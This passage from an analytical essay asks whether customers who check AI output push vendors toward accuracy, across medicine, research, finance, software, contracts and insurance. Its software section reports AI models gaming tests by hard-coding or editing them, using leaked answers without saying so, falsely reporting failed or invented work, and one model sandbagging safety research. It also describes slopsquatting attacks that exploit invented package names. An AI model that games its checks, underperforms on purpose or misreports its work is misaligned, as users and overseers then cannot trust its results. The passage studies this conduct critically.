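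Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objects that the audit concerns tools from 2024, that newer ones are better, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". He is right that the figures are a poor guide to current scribes, but they are still good evidence about the buyer, which approved the vendors even though it had the reviewers' comments. Clinician review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Guidelines told Ontario's doctors to review the notes, but the software did not make them confirm that they had, and experiments have found that clinicians sometimes accept AI advice they should have rejected. The Auditor General recommends making this confirmation compulsory. It would resemble a lawyer's signature under Rule 11, except that there would be no opponent to challenge it.

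A vendor that exaggerates its tool's accuracy may have to answer to a regulator, as Pieces Technologies did in a settlement with Texas, but one that is open about a mediocre tool only has to satisfy its buyers.

### A medical search engine that advertisers pay for

Doctors also use AI to answer clinical questions, such as which antibiotic suits a patient with kidney disease. These tools search medical literature and write answers with references, much as legal research tools do with cases. Doctors can open the references, but they will find it much harder to learn whether the advice was right, because some patients recover after poor treatment and others get worse after good treatment. Clinical answers are therefore close to a credence good, even for an expert.

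OpenEvidence is the most prominent of these tools. By February 2026, 757,000 doctors had signed up and investors had valued the company at $12 billion, according to MedCity News (2026). It supported 18 million consultations in December 2025. Doctors use it for free. Drug and device companies pay for short video advertisements matched to what the doctor is searching for (eWeek, *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation*).

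The argument about professional customers depends on the same people checking a tool and paying for it. Doctors check OpenEvidence's answers, but advertisers pay for the service. Accuracy still has some commercial value, because doctors who catch too many errors can leave, and advertisers won't pay to reach doctors who have left. But the company's revenue was running at about $100 million a year, or roughly $130 for each doctor who had signed up, so losing one doctor would reduce annual revenue by only that much on average. Doctors also can't offer to pay more for better answers.

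Advertisers and doctors would want different answers if the best treatment were a cheap generic drug and an advertiser sold an expensive alternative. This doesn't show that advertising has changed any of OpenEvidence's answers. A useful test would put the same questions to OpenEvidence and UpToDate, an older reference tool from Wolters Kluwer. EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics* contrasts the two because UpToDate carries no advertising. If payment by professionals makes tools more accurate, UpToDate should make fewer errors than OpenEvidence, especially on questions where an advertiser has a product to sell.

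OpenEvidence's business model was much the same in mid-2026. It had launched three models, which take about five seconds, 30 seconds and five minutes to answer, and all three were free to verified clinicians, according to the investment research site Sacra. This fits poorly with the view that people only get careful answers if they pay for them. But the company's chief executive said in May that an enterprise model was in the works, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence* page, and the company has been connecting its product to hospital systems such as Cedars-Sinai. If hospitals become paying customers, OpenEvidence will fit the argument better, but it will also have to sell to the kind of purchasing department it avoided by giving the product directly to doctors.

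### References that nobody looks up

Experts write, review and read medical research, but its references have gone largely unchecked. The audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in The Lancet in May 2026, covered 97.1 million references from 2.47 million open-access papers. According to The Decoder, the researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

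Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one PubMed-indexed paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had acted on almost none of the affected papers, though Topaz told ThePrint that "most people assume someone is checking."

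The inequality for when checking pays helps explain why so few people look up references. The papers had an average of about 39 references each. At the early 2026 rate of 57 fabrications per 10,000 papers, roughly one reference in 6,900 was fake. If a person spends $5 of time on each look-up, as in the earlier example, finding one fake costs about $34,000. A publisher that loses nothing when a fake gets through has no financial reason to spend that. Software makes the check far cheaper, as the audit shows, but a publisher that loses almost nothing from a fake still has little financial reason to pay for it.

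Most of the proposed remedies are meant to raise that loss. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly so that authors check more carefully. Topaz would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on the fakes, such as one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. In 91% of the affected papers, only one or two references appeared to be fabricated, and Topaz thinks many of these are honest mistakes by authors who didn't verify what an AI tool gave them. The publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns papers with suspicious references to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a few. PLOS was still exploring ways to screen references across all its journals.

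The audit doesn't show that AI models became less accurate. More authors used them, and a paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so the fake references published in early 2026 came from models of 2025 or before. Topaz and colleagues also don't rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, which sell fake research. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, complained that the team gave too little detail about how their AI system worked. The rate could well fall now that newer models rarely invent academic references, but the improvement would come from the models, since publishers have barely begun to check.

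Even if fabricated references became less common, patients could still be at risk. Review articles, on which clinical guidelines often rely, had a rate of fabricated references 57% higher than other papers. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, regards fabrications as the "tip of the iceberg", because AI tools also produce references that exist but are inaccurate or biased. These references are much harder to detect, and nobody has counted them on this scale.

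### Numbers and judgements in finance

In finance, analysts can check some of an AI tool's output against the accounts that public companies have to file. Comparing a revenue figure with the filing takes about a minute. Some errors are visible even without the filing, because the figures have to agree with one another. If a tool misreads one line of a balance sheet, for example, the two sides may no longer balance.

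Early tests of AI in finance concentrated on extracting financial data. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) traces them from TAT-QA in 2021, with more than 16,000 questions about tables and text, to FinanceBench, on which a version of GPT-4 had mixed results. By August 2026, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, described such extraction as a narrow task that current models have "largely saturated", meaning they score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart.

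Zhang and colleagues then tested models on a much wider range of investors' work. Experts wrote 220 questions and more than 11,000 marking criteria, about 50 per question. The strongest general model, Claude Fable 5, scored 49.2%. A system from Samaya, the company that built the test, scored 56.0%. Samaya's win on its own test deserves some suspicion, but the company published the questions and the grading code, so competitors can check the result. Thomson Reuters has not published as much of CoCoBench.

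The contrast between near-perfect extraction and mediocre analysis would arise if accuracy improves first where answers are easy to check, but also if copying a number is easier than understanding a business. Known answers help developers as well as customers, because developers can reward a model for getting them right during training, and they would do this with or without pressure from banks.

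Even a question with one correct answer can require considerable judgement. Finance Agent v2, a test described in *Thomson* (2026), includes a question about whether Centene, an American health insurer, owed a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and which year came closer. Insurers have to pay rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The AI has to find figures in two annual reports and apply the rebate rule to them correctly. As with a misattribution, a wrong answer could contain only genuine figures, so a colleague who checked each one against the filings would find no error. AI models do worst at analysing companies' disclosures and building financial models, where much depends on footnotes and on conventions that the question doesn't state.

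Judgements about the future can't yet be checked against a company's accounts. In *Frontier Financial Judgement*, Harris (2026) asked AI agents to pick out news that was new and mattered to a company's value, and compared their decisions with those of professional analysts on 656 items. The best agent agreed with the analysts on every label in only 52.4% of cases. The share of irrelevant articles wrongly flagged ranged from about 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to about 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a day with 200 irrelevant articles, an analyst would get about two false alarms from the first and 64 from the second. The analyst would quickly notice that difference, but might never learn about an important article that the tool had discarded.

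Professional analysts are an imperfect standard because they disagree. *FrontierFinance* relies on experts' marking criteria and Harris on experts' labels, but neither can show that the experts were right. The title of *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on grading financial models built by AI, states the same objection. *FinProBench* (2026) adds that tests rarely cover the complete reports and valuation models that clients pay for.

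*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) comes closer, since it compares whole investment reports by AI research agents with reports by professional analysts. The professionals did better on depth, coherence and overall quality, and the agents' reports were only "fair". But Google's Gemini scored highest, above even the professionals, for how well it set out its assumptions. Careful customers should value this because stated assumptions make a forecast easier to check, even if the forecast is no better.

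A customer may need years to judge a tool by whether its forecasts come true. Suppose a tool's calls on whether a share will beat the market are right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin. The customer needs about 400 independent calls to distinguish the tool's accuracy clearly from luck. At 20 calls a quarter, this takes five years, by which time the vendor will have replaced the model several times. In the earlier example based on Klein and Leffler's model, lengthening the delay from one year to five raises the yearly profit needed to keep a seller careful from about $5 to about $28.

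Trading firms have an advantage over hospitals because they lose their own money when they trade on a bad forecast, and their records of every trade let them measure the loss. But a firm that manages other people's savings may pass most of the loss on to its clients, who can't tell whether the AI, the manager or the market caused it.

### What bank regulators expect

Banks have more experience than almost any other customer in checking models they didn't build. American regulators issued guidance on the subject in 2011, after banks came to depend on statistical models for lending and trading. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

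The guidance describes a demanding customer. Before using a model, a bank should normally examine its design and test its performance. Afterwards, the bank should compare the model's outputs with what actually happened and keep watching for deterioration. The regulators also expect "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the vendor won't reveal the code or data. Few law firms or hospitals check their AI tools this thoroughly.

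The guidance has two large gaps. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The most developed system of customer checking in finance therefore covers a credit-scoring formula but not a chatbot that summarises loan applications.

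The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advises that banks must still manage generative AI under their general duties to control risk, but American Banker complains that regulators have left bankers to sort out the hard questions themselves. As of July 2026, the agencies planned to ask the industry for information about these tools but had not yet done so, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). FINRA, which oversees U.S. brokerages, similarly told its members in June 2024 that its existing rules on supervision and on communications with the public also apply to generative AI. Those rules make the firm responsible for what it sends to clients, but they don't set an acceptable error rate for the tool.

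The exclusion may be sensible, because the 2011 approach suits models that produce numbers. A bank can compare a model's predicted defaults with actual defaults every quarter. It can't do the same for a summary of a company's strategy unless it first decides what would count as a mistake. Even without guidance, large banks may well test their chatbots thoroughly to protect themselves, but the rules give them no particular reason to demand an error rate from the vendor.

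### Deloitte's partial refund

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on welfare that it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, flagged the errors, according to Newsday (2025). In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service.

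CFO Dive reports that Deloitte returned just over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000. That is roughly 22% of the fee. The sum is trivial for a firm of Deloitte's size, and the embarrassment of worldwide news coverage presumably hurt it more. But as a share of the price, the refund is a heavier penalty than the publisher of a medical paper with fabricated references usually faces.

The errors were the easiest kind to catch. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have looked up the papers, but the report passed through both organisations and stayed on a government website until an outsider with the right expertise happened to read it. Easy checks don't help if each party assumes another has done them. The department had paid partly to avoid doing the research itself.

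Deloitte said the corrections did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings, and recommendations" (Fortune, 2025). If that is true, the invented papers supported nothing important, and the client would have had little reason to check them or pay more for real ones. If it is false, the department received recommendations without the evidence it had paid for, and got back less than a quarter of the fee. Fortune also reports that a million-dollar Deloitte report for a government in Canada contained fabricated research, and that nobody had announced a refund by late November 2025.

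## Does automatic testing make software the best case?

Faulty code is usually found much sooner than the invented papers in Deloitte's report were, because programmers run it. If a program calls a function that doesn't exist, it stops with an error message that gives the line number. Programmers also write tests, short programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. A test for a sales tax function might check that $100 at 8% comes to $108. Large projects have thousands of tests, and each extra run takes almost no effort, so checking is worthwhile even when errors are very rare.

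Programmers can also change suppliers quickly. Many now use coding agents, language models that read files, edit code and run tests in a loop. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. According to the Japanese outlet @IT (2026), 39% used Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, at work, up from 18% in January. OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16% over the same period, while GitHub Copilot, the early leader, fell from 29% to 21% in a year. These figures show that a seller can lose customers within months, though not that people switched to get more accurate code.

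In Klein and Leffler's terms, customers notice poor quality early and can leave at once. If customers who check answers make AI truthful anywhere, they should do so in software.

### What a passing test shows

A test shows that the code gave the expected result on one input. Suppose a bug affects 1 input in 1,000. A hundred tests on random inputs have about a 10% chance of exposing it, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 3,000 tests. Programmers do better by choosing inputs that often cause trouble, such as an empty list or 29 February, but they can't test for problems that nobody thought of.

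Passing tests is also weaker evidence that code works when the author wrote it to pass those particular tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that each checked one feature, then ran hidden tests that combined the features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but pass rates were lower on the hidden ones, especially for smaller models.

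Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of how much the agents gamed the tests. Some of the gap may be ordinary error, since combining features is harder than building each one alone. Either way, a customer who looked only at the visible tests would have overestimated the software's quality. Tests also set only a minimum standard, so they won't expose a model that quietly does worse work than it could, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research in 2026.

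### When passing is the reward

AI companies also use tests to train their models. The model receives a software project and a description of a bug, writes a fix, and earns a reward if a set of tests passes. This avoids the main weakness of human ratings, because a confident explanation can't make a failing test pass. Scoring a fix also needs no human judgement, so a company can repeat the process a huge number of times.

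A model that can't solve the problem can still earn the reward if it finds another way to make the tests pass. It might write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, which programmers call hard-coding or special-casing. It might also change the test or search the computer for a copy of the official fix. Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. When tests supply the reward, a plainer name is test-gaming.

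If the model admits it couldn't fix the bug, it gets no reward, the same as for a failed attempt. Gaming the test can therefore raise its reward but never lower it, unless the company detects and penalises the trick. For the same reason, guessing is the better strategy on a benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know".

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors

After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, programmers complained that it special-cased tests. Anthropic had already described the problem in the model's system card, the testing report it publishes at release. The model would return expected values or alter tests, usually after several honest attempts had failed. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking in training. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers detected it in the training transcripts. Anthropic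 made partial fixes before release and advised customers to ask for general solutions and watch for unexpected changes to test files.

Three months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and reported that hard-coding had fallen by an average of 67% in Opus 4 and 69% in Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table gives the test-gaming rates behind those averages, including later corrections.

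| Where Anthropic measured test-gaming | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult coding problems, judged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| The same problems, judged by hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to hard-code | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
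| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |

The difficult problems all had honest solutions, but Anthropic picked ones that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to game. That choice probably exaggerates the improvement, since almost any other model would do better on problems selected for one model's failures. The impossible tasks resembled ordinary requests, except that a broken test or a missing component ruled out an honest pass. Anthropic later raised one of Opus 4's rates on these tasks from 5% to 19%. With the corrected rate, the reduction in the average of the six rates is about 61% for Opus 4, so the published 67% seems to predate the correction. Sonnet 4's reduction is still 69%.

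On the difficult problems, the rate of gaming detected by the classifier fell by 80% or more, but failures on hidden tests fell by less than half. Anthropic had also improved the classifiers it used to monitor training, so the new models may have improved most on the kinds of gaming that classifiers recognise. The gap may also exist because hidden tests catch honest mistakes as well as gaming, and better monitoring wouldn't remove those mistakes.

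In one of the impossible tasks, Anthropic asked for a function that calculates integrals, but one of the four tests expected 0.152621 when the correct value was about 0.8427. Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased all four tests, said that they passed, and listed the special cases among the features of its code. Opus 4 special-cased only the broken test and noted that the expected value seemed to be wrong. When the instructions ruled out hard-coding and asked the model to report incorrect tests, Opus 4 kept its correct code and reported the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still special-cased the broken test under the same instructions.

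Customers therefore got a model that was more honest about its work and much easier to correct. They didn't discover the problem, though their complaints may have made it more urgent, especially as Anthropic was trying to sell them Claude Code. Anthropic credits the improvement to better monitoring, repaired training environments, new evaluations and reviewers trained to spot gaming. A company worried about the safety of its models would have had reason to do all this even if it had no programmers as customers.

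### Test-gaming and false reports in 2026

Newer models still game tests when they can't pass honestly. *Reward Hacking*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports that on impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.6 gamed the tests at a rate of 45.0% and Claude Mythos Preview at 37.5%. An instruction not to game the tests reduced these rates to 37.5% and 20.0%. The problems may differ from those of 2025, so the figures don't establish a trend, but they show that asking for honest work fell far short of stopping the gaming.

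Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports how often the model tried to cheat during training. An older Claude model read samples of the training episodes and looked for attempts to obtain answers or hidden tests from outside the task. It flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Successful cheating was much rarer. In a large group of coding environments, training rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models.

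Another classifier checked for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On shared training environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases. In separate simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

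False reports are far more common when the work has gone badly. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's June system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of 65.2% of failed coding sessions, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. In training, the classifier for false reports had flagged Sonnet 4.6 in just 0.46% of episodes, about 140 times less often. A customer who saw only the training figure would badly underestimate how often Sonnet 4.6 hid a failure. The fall from 65.2% to about 4% is the best evidence that programmers now get more honest reports.

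Honesty about where a solution came from has improved much less. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks whose answers could be found somewhere in the project, for instance in a newer copy of the same package. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That was lower than Opus 5's rate, but no better than those of several earlier models. The customer gets a working fix and may not care how the model found it. But a copied fix is little evidence that the model could solve a similar problem without a leaked answer.

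A false report can also describe a test that never took place. An early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game, in a chat where it couldn't run code. It told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that it represented the runs as invented, which would make the statement dishonest as well as false. Running the finished game wouldn't have shown that the runs were invented, because the second strategy might really be better. The user would have needed a log of what the model had run.

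Like Anthropic's models, those from other companies look for shortcuts. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models from several companies 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, with no internet access and no copy of the answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for the solution at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui defines suspicious searching broadly, however, and includes listing the installed software, which an honest programmer might also do. The tasks were also much harder than most everyday work, so the results don't show how often an ordinary customer would see this behaviour.

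These searches can inflate the pass rates that customers use to compare models. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reran a benchmark of real bug fixes under stricter conditions, and the score of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.16% to 82.03%. On a related benchmark, Cursor's own model had the largest gap between standard and stricter scores, and the company says the standard score reflected both coding ability and access to known fixes. A seller has little reason to invent such a finding about its own product. Customers who choose models by the standard scores therefore reward some gaming as well as skill.

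### Invented package names

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are pieces of ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist. This is the software equivalent of a fabricated citation, and it should be even easier to catch because the installation fails with an error.

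An attacker can defeat that check by registering the invented name and uploading malicious code under it. The package then installs without an error. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that attackers can find names to register by asking popular models many questions and collecting the names that keep coming up.

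Spracklen and colleagues measured the problem by generating 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references, and open models invented 21.7%. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated the test with five leading models from 2026. All five invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. An attacker who registered those names could reach users of all five models. But the list is short enough for the registries to reserve the names themselves.

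*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that smaller models run on a programmer's own computer invented packages in 0% to 10% of runs on routine coding requests, and in 40% to 73% of runs on requests written to provoke the error. Most programmers make routine requests, so they may see the error too rarely to blame the seller for it.

Software can remove most of the problem without a better model. *PackMonitor* proposes blocking nonexistent package names while the model is writing. That doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name, so Raj and Sahu also train a classifier to judge whether an existing package looks suspicious. Counting the errors also requires care. Early versions of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* checked names against outdated lists and counted the names programmers use in code as package names. The Python package opencv-python, for example, appears in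 code as "cv2".

### Code that is almost right

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers in 2025. About 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), though 84% used the tools or planned to. The most common complaint was about answers that were almost right, named by 45% of developers according to Gülen's *Developer trust in AI tools is falling, survey finds* (2025) and by 66% according to other accounts of the survey. Such code runs and looks plausible, so the programmer has to read it closely to find the fault, as a lawyer has to read a judgment to find a misattribution.

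In the 2026 survey, nearly half of developers said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions, as @IT (2026) reports. Almost 79% considered it important for AI to cite its sources for code or technical answers. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told TechRadar that developers' scepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard".

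That safeguard has gaps. In a January 2026 survey by Sonar, which sells software for checking code, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project (@IT, 2026). Sonar benefits from making the gap between distrust and checking look large, but the result is plausible. Reading unfamiliar code takes more effort than running a test suite, and 38% said that AI code was harder to review than code written by people.

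AI coding tools are still worth using despite the extra time spent checking their output. In JetBrains's 2026 report, covered by the Chinese outlet IT之家 (2026), 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI output, and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. But 76% of regular users also said they coded faster. A team that gains more time than it loses will keep paying for almost-right code, and a seller can win its business with a faster tool as well as a more accurate one.

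### Proofs that a machine can check

A mathematical proof can cover every input, which no finite set of tests can do for most programs. In formal verification, someone writes a precise statement of what a program must do, called a specification, and then proves that the program satisfies it. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects invented steps and the model has to try again.

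Few projects have had the resources to prove their software correct. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Its proofs are eight times as long as the program. The proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs cheap enough for much more software, and would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it. For example, a model might prove that a program for opening image files can't crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. That would be far stronger than a test result, because no attacker could find a file within the limit that causes such a crash.

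A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something the programmer needs. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and a model could prove it correct. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. Similarly, a proof that a payroll program never has a memory error doesn't show that it pays anyone the right amount. The proof also relies on assumptions, such as that the computer's hardware works as described.

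A model that writes both the specification and the proof could make its task easier by writing a weaker specification. The customer therefore has to read the specification to see what the model has proved. The specification is often much shorter than the code, so this can save a lot of checking, but reading it takes training in formal logic that most programmers don't have. If the model falsely claims to have finished a proof, anyone can find out by running the checker.

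### Have programmers paid for honesty?

Models now give programmers more honest reports as well as higher pass rates, but honesty has improved unevenly. Dishonest summaries of failed sessions became much rarer between Sonnet 4.6 and the models released a few months later. Programmers who are told that a failed job succeeded will usually find out when they run the code, and will be annoyed. Undisclosed use of leaked answers is still common, and customers have no reason to complain about it because their code works.

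Customers' checking could explain this pattern, but so could Anthropic dealing with the most obvious lies first because its own classifiers also detect those more easily. The Claude 3.7 episode slightly favours the second explanation, since the classifiers found the fault when user testing hadn't. Sales could still have influenced how much effort the company put into fixing it.

A programmer's test suite also does little to reward a company for selling an honest model. If one model admits that it couldn't fix a bug and another writes code that handles only the tested cases, only the second will pass. A team that wants to reward the honest model has to keep some tests hidden from both, or include a few impossible tasks and see which model admits it can't do them. Anthropic does this before it releases a model, but few customers would go to the trouble when choosing a subscription.

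## Does the cost of an error reach the company that made the tool?

A programmer who finds faulty code written by an AI tool usually fixes it and carries on, and the company that made the tool keeps the subscription fee. The error costs the company only if the customer can claim the loss back, an insurer charges more for a worse tool, a court or regulator intervenes, or the customer leaves.

### What the contracts promise

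Model developers promise their business customers very little about accuracy. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* disclaims any warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free". Customers agree that nobody should rely on a factual statement in an output without checking it independently, and they must tell their own users this. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether outputs are accurate. OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, but not that the content will be correct.

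Companies that sell to a single profession offer no more protection. The general terms of Thomson Reuters (2023) make customers "solely responsible" for the accuracy and review of any output. Its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (January 2026) add no promise of accuracy. Its *AI Usage Policy* (2026) bars customers from using the tools to help give professional advice unless a qualified professional reviews the output first. A lawyer who files a draft from CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool, without reading it therefore breaks the company's rules as well as the court's. OpenEvidence (2025) also disclaims accuracy and makes doctors solely responsible for evaluating the output.

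| Seller | Who has to check the output | Usual limit on what the seller pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer and its users | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI | The customer | 12 months' payments |
| Thomson Reuters | The customer, through a qualified professional if the output supports advice | 12 months' charges for the service |
| OpenEvidence | The doctor | $100 |

OpenAI's limit seems unchanged in the January 2026 version of its terms. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary of that version, gives the same figure. The limits have exceptions for serious misconduct. For example, OpenAI's doesn't apply to gross negligence, and Thomson Reuters's doesn't apply to recklessness or to negligence that causes death or injury.

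These limits are small compared with the losses an error can cause. A lawyer who pays $200 a month for a research tool could recover at most $2,400 under a 12-month limit, about 6% of what the lawyer in *Flycatcher* had to pay for the opposing side's investigation. Even the $2,400 is unlikely, because the lawyer would have to show that the vendor broke a promise, and the vendor never promised accuracy. Thomson Reuters's customers also agree that they did not rely on any statement outside the contract, so it would be hard to sue under the contract over an advertising claim that hallucinations had fallen "to nearly zero".

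Some contracts even require the customer to cover the toolmaker's costs. If a business builds an application on OpenAI's models and a third party sues OpenAI over the application, the business has to cover OpenAI's costs. Doctors who use OpenEvidence agree to cover claims against the company that result from their use of the tool.

Both developers do take on one large risk for their customers. If someone sues a paying customer because an output infringes a copyright or another intellectual property right, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment, and its 12-month limit doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain a similar promise for business customers. These promises, called indemnities, have exceptions, and they don't depend on whether an output is true. A memo that cites six invented cases infringes nobody's copyright, so the indemnity wouldn't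 pay the lawyer anything.

There is a reasonable case for treating the risk of copyright infringement differently from the risk of factual error. The developer chose the training data, and a customer has no practical way to check whether a paragraph resembles one of billions of documents. The customer is better placed to check a fact, and might stop checking if the developer paid for every mistake. This argument works well for fabricated citations. It works less well for misattributions, which are slow to check and easy to miss, but the contracts make the customer responsible for catching those too.

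These are standard terms, and a big customer may get better ones. At Thomson Reuters, a customer's order form overrides the general terms, so a large law firm could in principle negotiate a guaranteed error rate. But the usage policy overrides the order form, so the firm's lawyers would still have to review the output.

### Who insures the mistakes

Professionals buy liability insurance, which pays when their mistakes harm a client or patient. In an example from National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, an AI scribe invents a critical note, the doctor doesn't catch the error, and a fatal misdiagnosis follows. This is an ordinary malpractice claim, so the doctor's policy should pay. Coverage is less clear if the software puts the invented note straight into a prescription order and no doctor makes a mistake.

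Ordinarily the doctor's insurer pays, not the company that made the scribe. An insurer can often try to recover its money from whoever else was at fault, but it generally takes over only the rights its customer had. If the hospital's contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, that limit will probably apply to the insurer too.

The insurer could still put pressure on the vendor by charging doctors more for using an inaccurate scribe. So far, insurers have mostly been deciding whether to cover AI at all. Most older policies don't mention it. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such "silent" policies, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that in 2025 AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude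 AI claims from standard business policies. It adds that AIG told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion.

In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes three, all for general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation in advertising. Professional liability insurers have also changed their policies. Research by the broker Willis, cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 they went from not mentioning AI to adding either explicit AI terms or absolute exclusions. Hamilton Select's exclusion, for example, applies to "any actual or alleged use of generative artificial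 intelligence by the insured".

An exclusion like this applies equally to a tool that is wrong once in a thousand answers and one that is wrong once in ten. Still, it leaves the loss with the professional, who then has more reason to check the output and look for a better tool. But the professional might also use less AI or change insurers. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose AI exclusions, it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

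### Policies that pay when a model underperforms

A few insurers do base their prices on how well a model works. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. The company says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the model's quality and the stability of its performance determine the premium. Munich Re's staff examine how the developer built the model and what might go wrong, such as unrepresentative training data. They then use past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short.

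An AI vendor can use such a policy to back a guarantee. In Munich Re's example, a company guarantees that its software will catch every fraudulent transaction. If the software misses one, the customer receives the amount lost and Munich Re bears the cost. According to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*, another version, sold with the insurer Mosaic, pays up to €15 million if a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance. Reinsurance News reports that claims can be settled quickly because they depend on measured performance.

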